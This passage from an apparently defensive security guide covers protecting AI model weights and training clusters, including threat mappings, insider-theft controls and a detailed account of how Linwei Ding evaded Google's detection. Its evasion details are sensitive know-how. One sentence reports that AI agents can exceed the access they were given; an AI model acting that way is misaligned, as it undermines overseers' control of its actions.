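| Accelerator calculations | Memory errors caused on purpose make a model less accurate | T1565.003 Runtime Data Manipulation | Partial: describes the effect but not the method |
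| High-speed network | Interception of training traffic | T1040 Network Sniffing | Partial: ordinary capture tools may not see this traffic |
| Job scheduler | Malicious jobs on many nodes | T1053.007 Container Orchestration Job | Good for Kubernetes; poor for Ray and Slurm, a scheduler from scientific computing |

Threats without an entry, such as leftover accelerator memory, belong on the developer's second list, which doesn't use prevalence scores.

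Other threats in the draft include attacks on the links between data centers that train one model together, and jobs designed to strain power or cooling. The draft also covers silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. This isn't an attack, but it could make sabotage harder to recognize, since engineers may blame a defective chip for a manipulated calculation.

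### Gaps in data-center standards

Security standards have many of the same gaps. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares widely used standards, including NIST's SP 800-53 and ISO 27001, with the needs of frontier model training. It concludes that many of their controls still apply, but that the standards weren't designed for this setting.

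One gap is that conventional standards concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data center, while training produces enormous volumes of traffic between machines inside it, where accelerator networks have no inspection points. Another gap is the management systems, including baseboard management controllers (BMCs) and schedulers, through which one compromise can spread across the cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating these systems as Tier 0, the most sensitive class, with isolated networks and tightly controlled access.

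Firmware is difficult to secure partly because few companies make AI hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better security. The study also finds too little guidance on protecting checkpoints, on signals that leak from equipment, and on monitoring fast enough to keep up with training. It analyzes data centers with one owner and one user, so it doesn't settle how a developer in a public cloud should share responsibility with its provider.

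New standards are coming. NIST's program for a July 2026 workshop listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3, a set of controls for SL5, and a security framework from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Monitoring without slowing training

Training a large model keeps thousands of accelerators in step. After each round of calculation they exchange results, and in the common synchronous form of training all of them wait for the slowest. Suppose a security sensor briefly delays a node in one round out of 1,000, at random. In a cluster of 1,000 nodes, the chance that at least one node is delayed in any given round is

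1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A delay that is rare on each machine can still affect most training rounds on a large cluster. How much this slows training depends on how long each delay lasts, which the developer should measure on a small cluster before buying a sensor for the large one.

Network traffic is hard to monitor in the many clusters that use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory with little involvement of either operating system. A sensor in the operating system may not detect these transfers, and a firewall that inspected each one would slow them down. Guo and Tomlinson call for detailed logging that doesn't reduce computing speed, but give no measurements of how such logging affects speed. They also note that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily, sometimes hourly, so monitoring has to distinguish attacks from ordinary faults.

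Responding to an intrusion is expensive too. Lumelsky and Elbaz give a price range for NVIDIA's A100 that starts at $3 per GPU-hour. At that price, stopping a hypothetical training run on 4,000 GPUs costs $12,000 an hour. The developer should decide who can stop a run, and on what evidence, before an intrusion happens.

The developer can do much of the useful monitoring without inspecting the training traffic. It can log every sign-in, API server request and checkpoint read without slowing training much. It can also run lightweight monitoring software on the nodes to record new processes and unexpected connections. For the high-speed network, strictly limiting which machines can join may be more practical than inspecting traffic.

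It also helps to compare measurements from separate sources. Ray's dashboard didn't reveal the hidden miner, but comparing GPU memory use with the list of scheduled jobs could have. BMCs record power use independently of the operating system, so their readings offer another comparison if the attacker doesn't control the BMCs.

### Choosing how far to separate projects

Wiz argues that containers are not a strong security barrier and recommends using at least one that is stronger, such as virtual machines. Stronger separation usually leaves more GPUs idle or creates more work for administrators.

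| Separation | What the projects still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A namespace for each project | Nodes, kernels, GPU drivers and the API server | Managing permissions |
| A virtual machine for each job | Physical machines and the API server | Slower starts; more work to connect GPUs |
| Dedicated nodes for each project | API server, network and often storage | Idle GPUs when a project has no jobs |
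| A separate cluster and cloud account | Identity provider, administrators and build system | Duplicate administration; GPUs are harder to reassign |

The choice depends on how far the developer trusts the code and what an escape would expose. Namespaces may be enough for research teams that already have access to each other's models. Customer code needs at least virtual machines, and dedicated GPUs are safer than shared ones. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody clears a GPU's memory after a job, the next tenant may be able to read what remains.

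Confidential computing processes data inside a protected hardware environment that administrators and the operating system cannot read. This could reduce how much the developer has to trust its cloud provider, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen an identity with permission to read the checkpoint.

The example developer should train its most valuable model in a separate cluster and cloud account. It can run outside code in virtual machines on dedicated nodes and keep ordinary research in namespaces on shared nodes. The separate cluster needs its own service accounts, signing keys and administrator roles. If one administrator account controls both clusters, an attacker who steals it can cross between them without escaping from a container.

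## Mapping theft and sabotage by insiders

The example path describes insiders badly because its first six steps give an outsider access that some employees already have. An engineer who can read the checkpoint, for example, starts at step 7. Separate clusters and signing keys also offer little protection against an administrator whose job is to manage them.

### Why the kill chain fits insiders poorly

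Suppose an engineer who maintains checkpoint storage decides to steal a model. Reconnaissance consists of reading internal documentation, which is part of the job. The engineer has nothing to weaponize or deliver, because the company issued the laptop and the login. Exploitation is unnecessary, since the storage service's access rules allow the request. The engineer also doesn't have to install a backdoor to stay in the network, or open a command channel to a laptop they already use. That leaves actions on objectives, in which the engineer reads a checkpoint, perhaps just as they did last week for legitimate work.

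A defender who filled in the kill-chain grid for an engineer who already has the right access would leave six of the seven rows almost empty. The only recent change may be the engineer's motive, because of a job offer, a debt, a grievance or a threat to a relative, and access logs don't record any of these. The kill chain is more useful against an insider who lacks the right access, such as a researcher who steals a colleague's token, because they have to take several of the same steps as an outsider.

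Sabotage requires permission to change things rather than read them. An insider might alter training data, weaken an evaluation or delete checkpoints. ATT&CK's entries for Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001) and Data Destruction (T1485) describe the effects well enough. But a deliberate error in a data filter looks the same as an accidental one, and its only visible sign may be a slightly worse model weeks later.

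### MITRE's catalog of insider techniques

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base* catalogs techniques that insiders have used on IT systems (TTP stands for tactics, techniques and procedures). The center built it from insider incidents that companies shared and from existing ATT&CK data. Sundar (2024) counts 47 techniques, 29 sub-techniques and 36 mitigations in it, but these numbers predate several ATT&CK releases.

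The security vendor CrowdStrike supplied much of the initial data. CrowdStrike quotes Jon Baker, then the center's research director, as saying that without such contributions the project would still be "talking about theory". The catalog shares ATT&CK's visibility bias because it can include only insiders who were caught and whose companies were willing to share the case.

Version 1 covered only technical actions, which left out acts such as workplace violence or smuggling documents out on one's person. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense widened the scope in version 2 after its researchers noticed useful non-technical details in the case data. It calls these details observable human indicators and defines them as objective or quantifiable facts about a person, their job or their role, so a resignation date would qualify. The definition excludes beliefs, feelings and opinions, such as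 a manager's impression that someone seems unhappy, and anything related to race, national origin, religion, sex, age or disability.

The indicators matter because most of the technical actions are ordinary. In a roadmap for 2026, Sundar mentions dozens of sequences in which insiders used seemingly benign techniques for malicious ends, such as zipping files and running ipconfig, a command that displays network settings. Zipping a folder of results creates the same log entry whether a researcher is preparing for a conference or taking the results to a competitor. The center calls such actions ambiguous techniques.

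The center's earlier research on these techniques, which wasn't specific to insiders, grouped them by what the attacker was trying to do and identified the logs a defender would need to recognize each case. It then scored the log sources by how consistently they produce reliable detections. In 2026 the center plans to apply this method to the insider catalog. For the zipped folder, useful context might include where the file went next, whether the researcher works on that project and whether they have resigned. The center also plans to document the technology, policy and governance an insider program needs before it can use the results. Sundar gives no error rates for the insider work, so it isn't yet clear how much the context will help.

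A separate MITRE project, the Insider Threat Framework Initiative, goes further into the person's state of mind. It uses raw case data from government and industry to find common indicators, including psycho-social characteristics as well as digital and physical ones. MITRE argues that existing frameworks ignore psycho-social factors, look only at computer activity or depend on poor data. If motive is the decisive change, this approach gets closer to the cause than a list of job facts. But it also requires employers to judge employees' inner lives, and those judgments are easy to get wrong and hard to justify to the employees. The narrower indicators are a safer choice for a developer starting an insider program.

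### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps GPUs run efficiently in its AI data centers. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software of those data centers. He did not take model weights. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes the theft in detail. It is the prosecution's version of events, though the theft convictions still stand.

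According to the indictment, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. He copied text from internal documents into Apple Notes on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs from Google's network. Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese startup, Rongshu, emailed him about an offer to become its chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company.

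Google already had many of the controls that a security consultant would recommend. It logged certain data transfers, authenticated every device, required two-factor authentication, and used both software and human analysts to look for suspicious activity. The copying got past these controls partly because it went through Apple Notes. A Google security manager testified that cutting and pasting removed information that identified Google as the author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). The copying also averaged only about three files a day (a thousand over 346 days), which is unlikely to trigger an alert for bulk copying.

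Google did detect a later upload, which Ding made from China to a second personal account on December 2, 2023. When an investigator questioned him on December 8, he said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The company then suspended his access, searched his network activity history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

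The evidence had been in Google's records for up to 19 months. If Google had searched the same history on December 8, it could probably have found the uploads three weeks earlier. Instead it accepted a statement from the person under suspicion. His public role at another company led to the search, and it is the kind of fact that an observable human indicator is supposed to capture.

The table matches his acts to ATT&CK as informally as the earlier comparisons did.

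| Act | Closest technique | Would it look like normal work? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading internal design documents | T1213 Data from Information Repositories | Yes; his job gave him access |
| Pasting their text into Apple Notes | T1074.001 Local Data Staging | Yes; many people take notes this way |
| Converting the notes to PDFs that didn't identify Google as the author | T1036 Masquerading (partial) | Yes, unless someone compares them with the originals |
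| Uploading the PDFs to a personal account | T1567.002 Exfiltration to Cloud Storage | Partly; the destination is the main clue |
| Uploading more files while in China | T1567.002 again | Less so; Google noticed within a week |
| Having a colleague scan his badge in California | None | Yes in the badge log, but not on camera |
| Stating that he had deleted all copies | None | It would look like cooperation |

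The badge scans took place on December 4, 6 and 8, while Ding was in China. Google had an alert for employees whose badge and login appear in different places, but prosecutors do not mention it in their account of how Google caught him. Google discovered the scans on December 29, when investigators watched footage from the building's entrance.

Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not taken reasonable steps to protect the documents, which trade secret law requires. They said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors had alleged that Google restricted the trade secrets to staff who needed them for their jobs. The jury convicted Ding anyway, but a developer should take the argument seriously, because broad access makes theft easier and gives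 the thief a defense in court.

The jury also found Ding guilty of economic espionage, but on August 20, 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of those charges. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. The main uploads had ended months earlier. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* In October, Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over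 US AI trade-secret theft*.

The acquittal concerned motive. Prosecutors had Ding's emails, travel dates and business presentations, but in the judge's view they still couldn't prove that he intended to benefit the Chinese government when he copied the files. A security team that sees only file transfers will usually know much less about the person's motive.

A single case is also a poor basis for choosing controls. Baker advised defenders not to focus on the techniques of the most recent insider in the news. A developer that blocked uploads from Apple Notes, for example, would stop very few thieves.

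### Why most alerts about insiders are false

Suppose the example developer buys a detector that reviews everyone's behavior once a month. One of the 600 employees is a thief, and the detector flags 1% of innocent staff each month (the figures are invented). The expected number of false alerts is

599 × 0.01 ≈ 6 a month

or about 72 a year. If the detector also flags the thief every month, six of the seven monthly alerts are false. A detector that notices the thief only half the time does worse:

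0.5 / (0.5 + 5.99) ≈ 8%

so about 92% of its alerts concern innocent people.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes a thief is always present. If a thief is active for only one year in ten, the detector would produce about six true alerts and 720 false ones over the decade, so fewer than 1% would be true. By the time a true alert arrived, analysts would have spent years learning to expect false ones.

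If the false alerts fall at random, the detector flags 599 × (1 − 0.99¹²) ≈ 68 innocent employees at least once in a year. In practice they probably won't, because someone whose job involves moving large files may set off the detector every month.

Requiring two independent signals, each with a 1% false alarm rate, would reduce the false alerts to about 0.06 a month. But real signals are rarely independent. For example, people who are about to leave a company often both copy personal files and work odd hours, even though most of them aren't stealing anything.

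Monitoring is more reliable when it covers fewer people. If only 20 employees can read a finished checkpoint and the thief is one of them, the same detector produces about 0.2 false alerts a month, and an analyst can investigate each one thoroughly. Restricting access therefore improves detection as well as prevention. A decoy checkpoint that nobody has a reason to open could also keep false alerts low.

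### Controls that don't depend on spotting the thief

Since motive is hard to observe and most alerts are false, the developer should rely mainly on controls that work whoever the thief is.

**No one should have standing access to weights.** Requiring a temporary, approved role helps protect against misuse of credentials (T1078.004) by their rightful owners as well as by thieves. If engineers must give a reason for each request to read a checkpoint (T1530), investigators can later compare that reason with what the engineer did. The same rule should apply to the developer's own AI agents, which can also exceed the access they were given, as OpenAI reported in August 2026.

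**Two-person approval** forces a thief to deceive or recruit a colleague, which can be easy. In the Ding case, the colleague who scanned his badge was a former intern, according to Bloomberg Government, and did it because Ding asked. Approvers should therefore come from outside the requester's reporting line and know enough about the work to question a weak reason. Approval becomes a formality if one person handles 50 requests a day.

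**Separation of duties.** Nobody who can read the weights should also be able to change the storage permissions or delete the access logs. To guard against sabotage, a second engineer should review changes to training data and evaluation code, and the people who can delete checkpoints should not control the backups. Reviewers will miss some deliberate errors, as they miss many accidental ones, but review creates a record of who proposed each change.

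**Limits on copying.** Training jobs have to read checkpoints quickly inside the cluster, so the developer should limit how much data can leave it. Under an illustrative cap of 10 GB a day, copying out the example developer's 2 TB checkpoint would take 200 days. A cap does almost nothing to protect documents, since Ding's files would probably have fit under any cap that let people work. To protect documents, the developer can block uploads to personal accounts from company laptops, though an employee can still photograph the screen.

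**Departure checks.** When someone resigns, the security team should remove access to weights the same day and review at least a year of that person's transfers. It should do the same after any confirmed upload to a personal account. A one-year review in December 2023 could have found part of Ding's copying but would have missed the first six months, so the developer may want to keep transfer logs for more than a year.

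### Trust, privacy and research speed

Researchers may object that such measures treat them as suspects. The objection is strong against behavioral monitoring, because detectors flag many innocent people. It is weaker against access rules that apply to everyone, including executives, because a rule that nobody may open the weights alone doesn't single anyone out. The rule can also protect staff, since an employee who can't copy a checkpoint without a colleague's approval is less useful to a blackmailer.

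Privacy is a harder problem because human indicators require the security team to combine records about travel, resignations and outside work. Applying the exclusions in the center's definition doesn't ensure fairness. For example, Google automatically limits network access for employees who travel to certain countries, including China. Travel is an objective fact, but this rule affects employees with family in China more than others, so it can be a partial proxy for national origin, which the definition excludes. The developer can reduce the harm by consulting personal records only after a technical alert, restricting who sees them and deleting them after a set period, though some unfairness will probably remain. It should also tell staff what it collects.

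How much insider controls slow research depends on what the company is protecting. Most researchers can use the model through an internal service and don't need the weights as files, so requiring approval for checkpoint access should affect only a small group. Protecting research methods is more disruptive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the central principle for this, dividing information so that fewer people know the whole method. They think a company could probably reach their third level of protection, which includes a formal insider program, and still be recognizable as a company. Their two highest levels include government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A laboratory that depends on researchers discussing half-finished ideas could lose more from such restrictions than from an occasional leak, and Brass-Gershovich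 and colleagues leave that judgment to each organization.

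## Turning techniques into controls with NIST SP 800-53

So far the mapping has produced advice, such as rejecting privileged pods and requiring approval for access to weights. To turn advice into a control, a developer has to give it a setting, an owner and a test. The developer can take the general wording from SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls, and use ATT&CK to decide which controls it needs.

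### The structure of SP 800-53

SP 800-53 divides its controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for Access Control and SR for Supply Chain Risk Management. A base control states a general requirement, and numbered enhancements add to it. For example, AC-3 (Access Enforcement) requires a system to enforce its access rules, and the enhancement AC-3(2) requires two authorized people to approve certain actions.

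AC-3(2) leaves the list of actions blank for each organization to fill in. Many controls contain such blanks, called parameters. For instance, the enhancement SC-7(10) requires an organization to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses. A company could choose to test every ten years and still meet the written requirement, so a well-chosen control can provide little protection if its parameters are weak.

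SC-7(10) doesn't specify how to prevent exfiltration. This generality lets a hospital and an AI developer use the same catalog, but leaves most engineering decisions to them. NIST also revises the catalog. Its August 2025 release, 5.2.0, focuses on software updates and patches (NIST, 2025).

### How the Center for Threat-Informed Defense links controls to techniques

The center works from ATT&CK's mitigations. The four steps in its *Mapping Methodology* are to study a mitigation, study a technique it applies to, look for SP 800-53 controls that fit both, and record the links. For example, if ATT&CK lists software updates as a mitigation for a technique, an analyst might link that technique to SI-2 (Flaw Remediation).

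A link between a control and a technique means that an analyst thinks the control could help if the organization implements it well. The labels suggest more than this, since a mitigation "mitigates" a technique in ATT&CK's data and the center labels its own links "Protects". But the methodology describes mitigations as concepts and tools that "may prevent" a technique. *Mapping Cyber Resiliency to the ATT&CK Framework* (Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues, 2021), which presents a separate MITRE mapping, more explicitly describes the "potential effects" of controls, on the condition that an organization tailors, implements and uses them properly.

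*How to map MITRE ATT&CK against security controls* (Bradbury, 2021) puts the first release of the mapping, from December 2020, at more than 6,300 links. In October 2025, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense listed 5,047 links from 107 controls for Revision 5, the current revision of SP 800-53. These totals aren't directly comparable, because the first release covered two revisions and the center later removed duplicates and errors. For Revision 5 alone, the center had 4,191 links when it used version 8.2 of ATT&CK, fewer than in October 2025.

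The October 2025 mapping followed ATT&CK 14.1, but the center may have updated it since. Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) builds on the center's NIST mapping and has "16-1" in its file name. If that number refers to ATT&CK 16.1, the NIST mapping is four versions behind version 20. Otherwise, it may still follow 14.1, which is six versions behind.

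The mapping also leaves out much of SP 800-53. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope*, it covers 11 of the 20 control families. It excludes controls that only monitor attackers and techniques that attackers use before they get in. It maps only to base controls, so it can lead a developer to AC-3 but not to the two-person rule in AC-3(2). Separately, MITRE's *Mappings* links SP 800-53 to D3FEND, a catalog of countermeasures.

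### Three techniques from the example path

The example developer applies the whole procedure to three steps of the attack on its checkpoint: escaping the container (T1611), reading the checkpoint (T1530) and copying it to an outside account (T1537).

The developer can start with Mappings Explorer, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's website for searching the links between ATT&CK techniques and NIST controls. For example, the controls listed for escape to host (T1611) include AC-2 (Account Management) and AC-3 (Access Enforcement). The lists can be uneven, even for similar techniques. The center lists 12 controls for exfiltration over a symmetrically encrypted connection (T1048.001). For asymmetric encryption (T1048.002), it lists those 12 and at least ten more, including account management and least privilege. The type of encryption hardly explains why account management would help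 in only one case, so the developer should also read the lists for neighboring techniques.

For container escape, the developer rejects AC-2 because the attacker already has a researcher's valid account. It keeps AC-3 and adds CM-7 (Least Functionality), which has a blank where the developer lists prohibited functions. One admission policy can implement both controls by rejecting pods that request privileged mode or access to the node's own folders.

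The policy doesn't help against flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, so the developer also needs SI-2, which lets the developer set the update deadline. Wiz published the details of the toolkit's 2025 flaw two days after NVIDIA's bulletin. A 30-day deadline would have left the nodes exposed for four weeks after Wiz's publication, so the developer chooses 48 hours.

**Reading the checkpoint.** In step 7, the attacker has an identity with permission to read the checkpoint. Cloud storage usually decrypts a file for any such identity, so encrypting stored files under SC-28 (Protection of Information at Rest) would not stop the attacker. The two-person rule in AC-3(2) would not either if it applied only to people, because the attacker uses a machine's credentials. Nobody could approve every read by a training job. The developer therefore removes checkpoint access from machine roles under AC-6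 (Least Privilege) and applies AC-3(2) to granting permission. Two people must approve before any identity, human or machine, gets permission to read a finished checkpoint.

A firewall at the edge of the company's network is a common way to implement SC-7 (Boundary Protection). It may not detect data being copied out to another account at the same cloud provider, because the data need not cross that network. The developer instead uses AC-4 (Information Flow Enforcement), fills in the control's blank for flow rules with a list of approved destination accounts, and enforces the list across its whole cloud organization.

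Apart from AC-2 and AC-3 for T1611, the candidate controls in the table come from the wording of SP 800-53, so the developer should check them against the center's lists. The settings and owners are invented.

| Step of the procedure | T1611 Escape to Host | T1530 Data from Cloud Storage | T1537 Transfer Data to Cloud Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate controls | AC-2, AC-3, CM-7, SI-2 | AC-3(2), AC-6, SC-28 | AC-4, SC-7, SC-7(10) |
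| Rejected, with the reason | AC-2: the attacker has a valid account | SC-28: storage decrypts the file for any permitted identity | SC-7 as a network firewall: the copy may not cross the company's network |
| Implementation | Admission policy; automatic updates on GPU nodes | No checkpoint access for machine roles; approval of new permissions | A cloud-wide rule that blocks copies to unlisted accounts |
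| Parameter | CM-7: no privileged mode or node folders for researchers' jobs. SI-2: critical updates within 48 hours | AC-3(2): every grant of permission to read a finished checkpoint | AC-4: the list of approved accounts. SC-7(10): a test every month |
| Owner | Head of the cluster team | Head of model storage | Head of cloud security |
| Test that would show failure | The cluster accepts a researcher's request for a privileged pod, or a node lacks a critical update after 48 hours | A machine role can read a harmless file stored beside the checkpoint, or one administrator can grant access alone | A harmless file from the checkpoint bucket arrives in an unlisted account that the security team controls |

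The tests try the forbidden action because checking that a policy exists wouldn't reveal an exception someone added last month. The owner should be able to change the setting, but someone else should run the test.

The developer can also test whether it would notice an escape that the policy missed. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Escape to Host* (2025) looks for privileged containers and unusual folder access, followed by a process running on the host outside normal isolation. The cluster team could reproduce this sequence on a spare node and check whether it triggers an alert.

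### What the links leave out

A few broad controls can make a plan look complete. In the October 2025 mapping, the nine Configuration Management controls have 1,120 links to ATT&CK techniques, an average of 124 each. The mapping links CM-6 (Configuration Settings) to credential dumping, hidden command traffic and several kinds of exfiltration, each of which requires different settings. A developer that marked CM-6 as "in place" could claim to have addressed all of them after securing only its laptops. Developers should record the control separately for each technique, with the relevant setting.

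The links also don't indicate how strongly a control protects against a technique. AC-3 has the same "Protects" label for T1611 whether the developer blocks every risky pod or only some. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense does rate strength in its mappings of cloud products. For T1611, it gives AWS Config, which can find risky container settings, an overall score of "Partial" because attackers may find other ways out of the container. Such a rating is more useful than a bare link, but it applies to the product, not to how a particular company has set it up.

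ATT&CK offers no mitigation for certain techniques that use ordinary functions, such as looking up a machine's network settings. The center's method starts from mitigations, so it cannot link these techniques to preventive controls. The developer has to rely on detection or make the information less useful to an attacker. The mapping gives limited help with detection because it links the general control SI-4 (System Monitoring) to many techniques but excludes the whole Audit and Accountability family, which contains the detailed requirements for logs.

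Ranking controls by number of links would put guards, staff vetting and supplier checks near the bottom. The physical and personnel families have no links because the center excluded them, and Supply Chain Risk Management has 52, about 1% of the total. As with the ranking of techniques, the low numbers reflect what the sources cover, so the developer needs another source for these controls.

The last problem is that the mapping goes out of date as ATT&CK changes. *The Best Defense is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK* (Bergeron, 2024) counted 107 added and 480 modified techniques between versions 9 and 16. Identifiers can change too. Disabling cloud logs was T1562.008 in version 14.1 but is T1685.002 in version 20, so an analyst who searches the older mapping for the new identifier will find nothing and could wrongly conclude that no control applies.

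Bergeron announced in December 2024 that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense would publish a new mapping every six weeks, but the NIST mapping was still at version 14.1 ten months later. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes an editing tool that flags links to techniques whose identifier, name, description or mitigations have changed. The center reports that focusing on such changes cut the labor for an earlier NIST update by 75%. An analyst still has to judge whether the control fits the changed technique. Jon Baker of the center told Bradbury that mappings are "often error prone and difficult to maintain", which is a good reason to have a second person review them.

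### Control sets for AI developers and cloud services

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) starts from a class of attacker and selects controls that could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5). It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025 with participants from several AI developers. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53 that keeps the catalog's base requirements, fills in some of the parameters and adds guidance for AI systems.

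The draft overlay has 43 entries in 10 families. One entry, a supplier inventory, comes from NIST's SP 800-161 on supply chains. The draft covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and chip features, so a complete SL5 set would be much larger.

The selection differs from what a developer would get by following the center's links. Seven of the 43 entries concern physical protection, personnel or program management, which the center leaves out, and nine concern supply chains, for which it has few links. Of the 43, 21 are enhancements, which the center doesn't map individually. The task force took many of the physical requirements from existing US government rules for rooms that hold secret information. The task force doesn't cite ATT&CK techniques, although the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes RAND's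 attack vectors and security levels as background to the project.

Starting from the attacker's abilities is most useful when nobody knows the attacker's methods. For SC-7(10), Thiergart and colleagues require hardware that limits how fast data can leave the isolated networks that hold model weights. The limit slows a theft that uses T1537, T1048.001 or a method no catalog contains, even if nobody detects the attempt. This approach depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave. The draft doesn't set the rate, which depends on the model's size and how long a theft would have to take.

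This approach can also lead to very expensive requirements. The draft requires each isolated network to sit in a single facility and large transfers between facilities to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible. They also require screening of all outside data for hostile content, but concede that the best available methods don't stop sophisticated attackers. Because the overlay doesn't link its controls to techniques, a developer has to work out which attack each control should stop and how to test that control.

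RAND's SL3 standard presumably also starts from an attacker class, as the SL scale does. NIST's workshop program lists Jair Aguirre of RAND as the speaker on the standard but doesn't detail its controls. An SL3 standard would be closer to the example developer's needs than the SL5 overlay, though the developer would need more protection against OC4.

NIST's overlays for AI systems start from existing rules. Corsec, a company that helps vendors get security certifications, lists the project as "SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems". A company that already uses SP 800-53 could adopt such an overlay with little retraining or new paperwork. It would still need to check the selected controls against the attacks it expects, because a standard control may not affect any step of a likely theft.

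The Cloud Controls Matrix also began as a set of rules. It is the Cloud Security Alliance's catalog of controls for cloud services and isn't specific to AI. In January 2026, MITRE (2026) announced that the center and its partners, including CrowdStrike and two large banks, had mapped it to ATT&CK. Because the controls were written before they were matched to techniques, the mapping can reveal techniques that no control addresses, but it can't supply the missing controls. A developer that rents its cluster could use the mapping to ask its cloud provider which techniques the provider's controls address.

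The example developer could combine these sources by using the three techniques for its first controls, then borrowing the rate limit from the SL5 overlay without adopting the shielded rooms. It should record where each control came from, because the origin affects when to review it. The developer should review the rule against copies to unlisted accounts when ATT&CK changes T1537 or attackers find another way to move the data, and the rate limit when checkpoints become smaller or customers need larger outputs. A control that a customer's contract requires may have to stay even if no technique on the list justifies it.

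## Choosing where along the attack to place controls

The example developer has chosen controls for steps 5, 7 and 8 of the attack on its checkpoint. It could instead spend the same money on securing laptops and sign-ins, at steps 1 to 3. There are good arguments both for stopping intruders as early as possible and for assuming that they will get in and protecting their target.

### The argument for stopping intruders early

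Even if breaking any one phase is enough to stop an intrusion, Hutchins and colleagues prefer to break an early one. Delivery, exploitation and installation have already succeeded by the time a defender detects command traffic. A defender who looks only at what happens after the break-in also has fewer clues, and an attacker can get past that defender by switching backdoors.

The main evidence in the kill chain paper is a series of three malicious emails that Lockheed Martin received in March 2009. The third email exploited a flaw in PowerPoint that Microsoft did not yet know about, so no patch existed. But the attackers reused their backdoor, their method of scrambling files and one of their internet addresses. Lockheed Martin recognized these and stopped the attack at delivery. The case shows that an early defense can work against an unknown exploit if the attacker reuses something else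 that the defender has seen before.

Detecting an attack early probably saves money in a single incident, since deleting an email costs less than replacing a cluster's signing key. But early defenses may cost more to run, because they have to check every email and package that reaches 600 people, whereas perhaps 20 people ever need to open a finished checkpoint. Hutchins and colleagues claim that early detection lowers the defender's risk and raises the attacker's costs, but not that it saves the defender money.

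### The courses-of-action matrix

Hutchins and colleagues propose a grid of phases and responses that doesn't by itself give priority to early phases. Detecting an attack means noticing it, denying it means making the step impossible, and disrupting it means interrupting the step once it has begun. Degrading an attack makes it slower or less effective, and deceiving an attacker means feeding them false information. The sixth response, destroy, has no entries in the original grid, and a private company can rarely attack an intruder's equipment lawfully.

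In the original grid, the row for actions on objectives contains audit logs (detect), limits on network traffic (degrade) and decoys (deceive), but nothing under deny or disrupt. A developer can fill those two cells because it decides who may read its checkpoint and where copies may go.

| Response | Step 1: tampered package | Step 7: reading the checkpoint | Step 8: copying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
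| Detect | Alert when a new package reads credential files | Log every read and alert on unfamiliar identities | Alert on unusual volumes or destinations |
| Deny | Withhold new versions for a few days | Give machine roles no access to checkpoints | Block copies to unlisted accounts |
| Disrupt | Cut the laptop off from the network | Revoke the session during the read | Stop the transfer |
| Degrade | Keep powerful credentials off the laptop | Offer the model through a narrow interface | Limit the outgoing data rate |
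| Deceive | Decoy credentials | Decoy checkpoint | None |

### The argument for assuming a breach

RAND advises developers at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. An attacker may be an insider, know about unpublished flaws, or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. A developer that assumes this can't rely on keeping every attacker out.

AI developers have particular reason to place controls late in the attack, near the model weights. Attackers can get in through a package, an editor extension, a fake sign-in page or a phone call to the help desk, and most of these depend on software and people outside the security team's control. There are fewer routes to the weights. A checkpoint is stored in certain buckets, where training jobs, model servers and backups read it. The developer set up each of these routes and can close or narrow them.

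The developer loses this advantage if it has forgotten about any copies of the weights. RAND notes that an attacker can still steal the weights if one less secure copy exists, however good the other security is. It therefore treats keeping all copies in a small number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls.

The objection to late defenses in the 2009 case is also weaker here. A rule that recognizes a particular backdoor fails when the attacker changes the backdoor, but a rule that blocks a machine role from reading the checkpoint works whatever tools the attacker uses, as long as the attacker can't change the rule.

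### Testing both arguments with numbers

Suppose the developer has one control at each of the eight steps, and each control has a 30% chance of stopping the attacker (all the probabilities here are invented). If the controls work independently, the share of attempts that succeed is

0.7⁸ ≈ 6%

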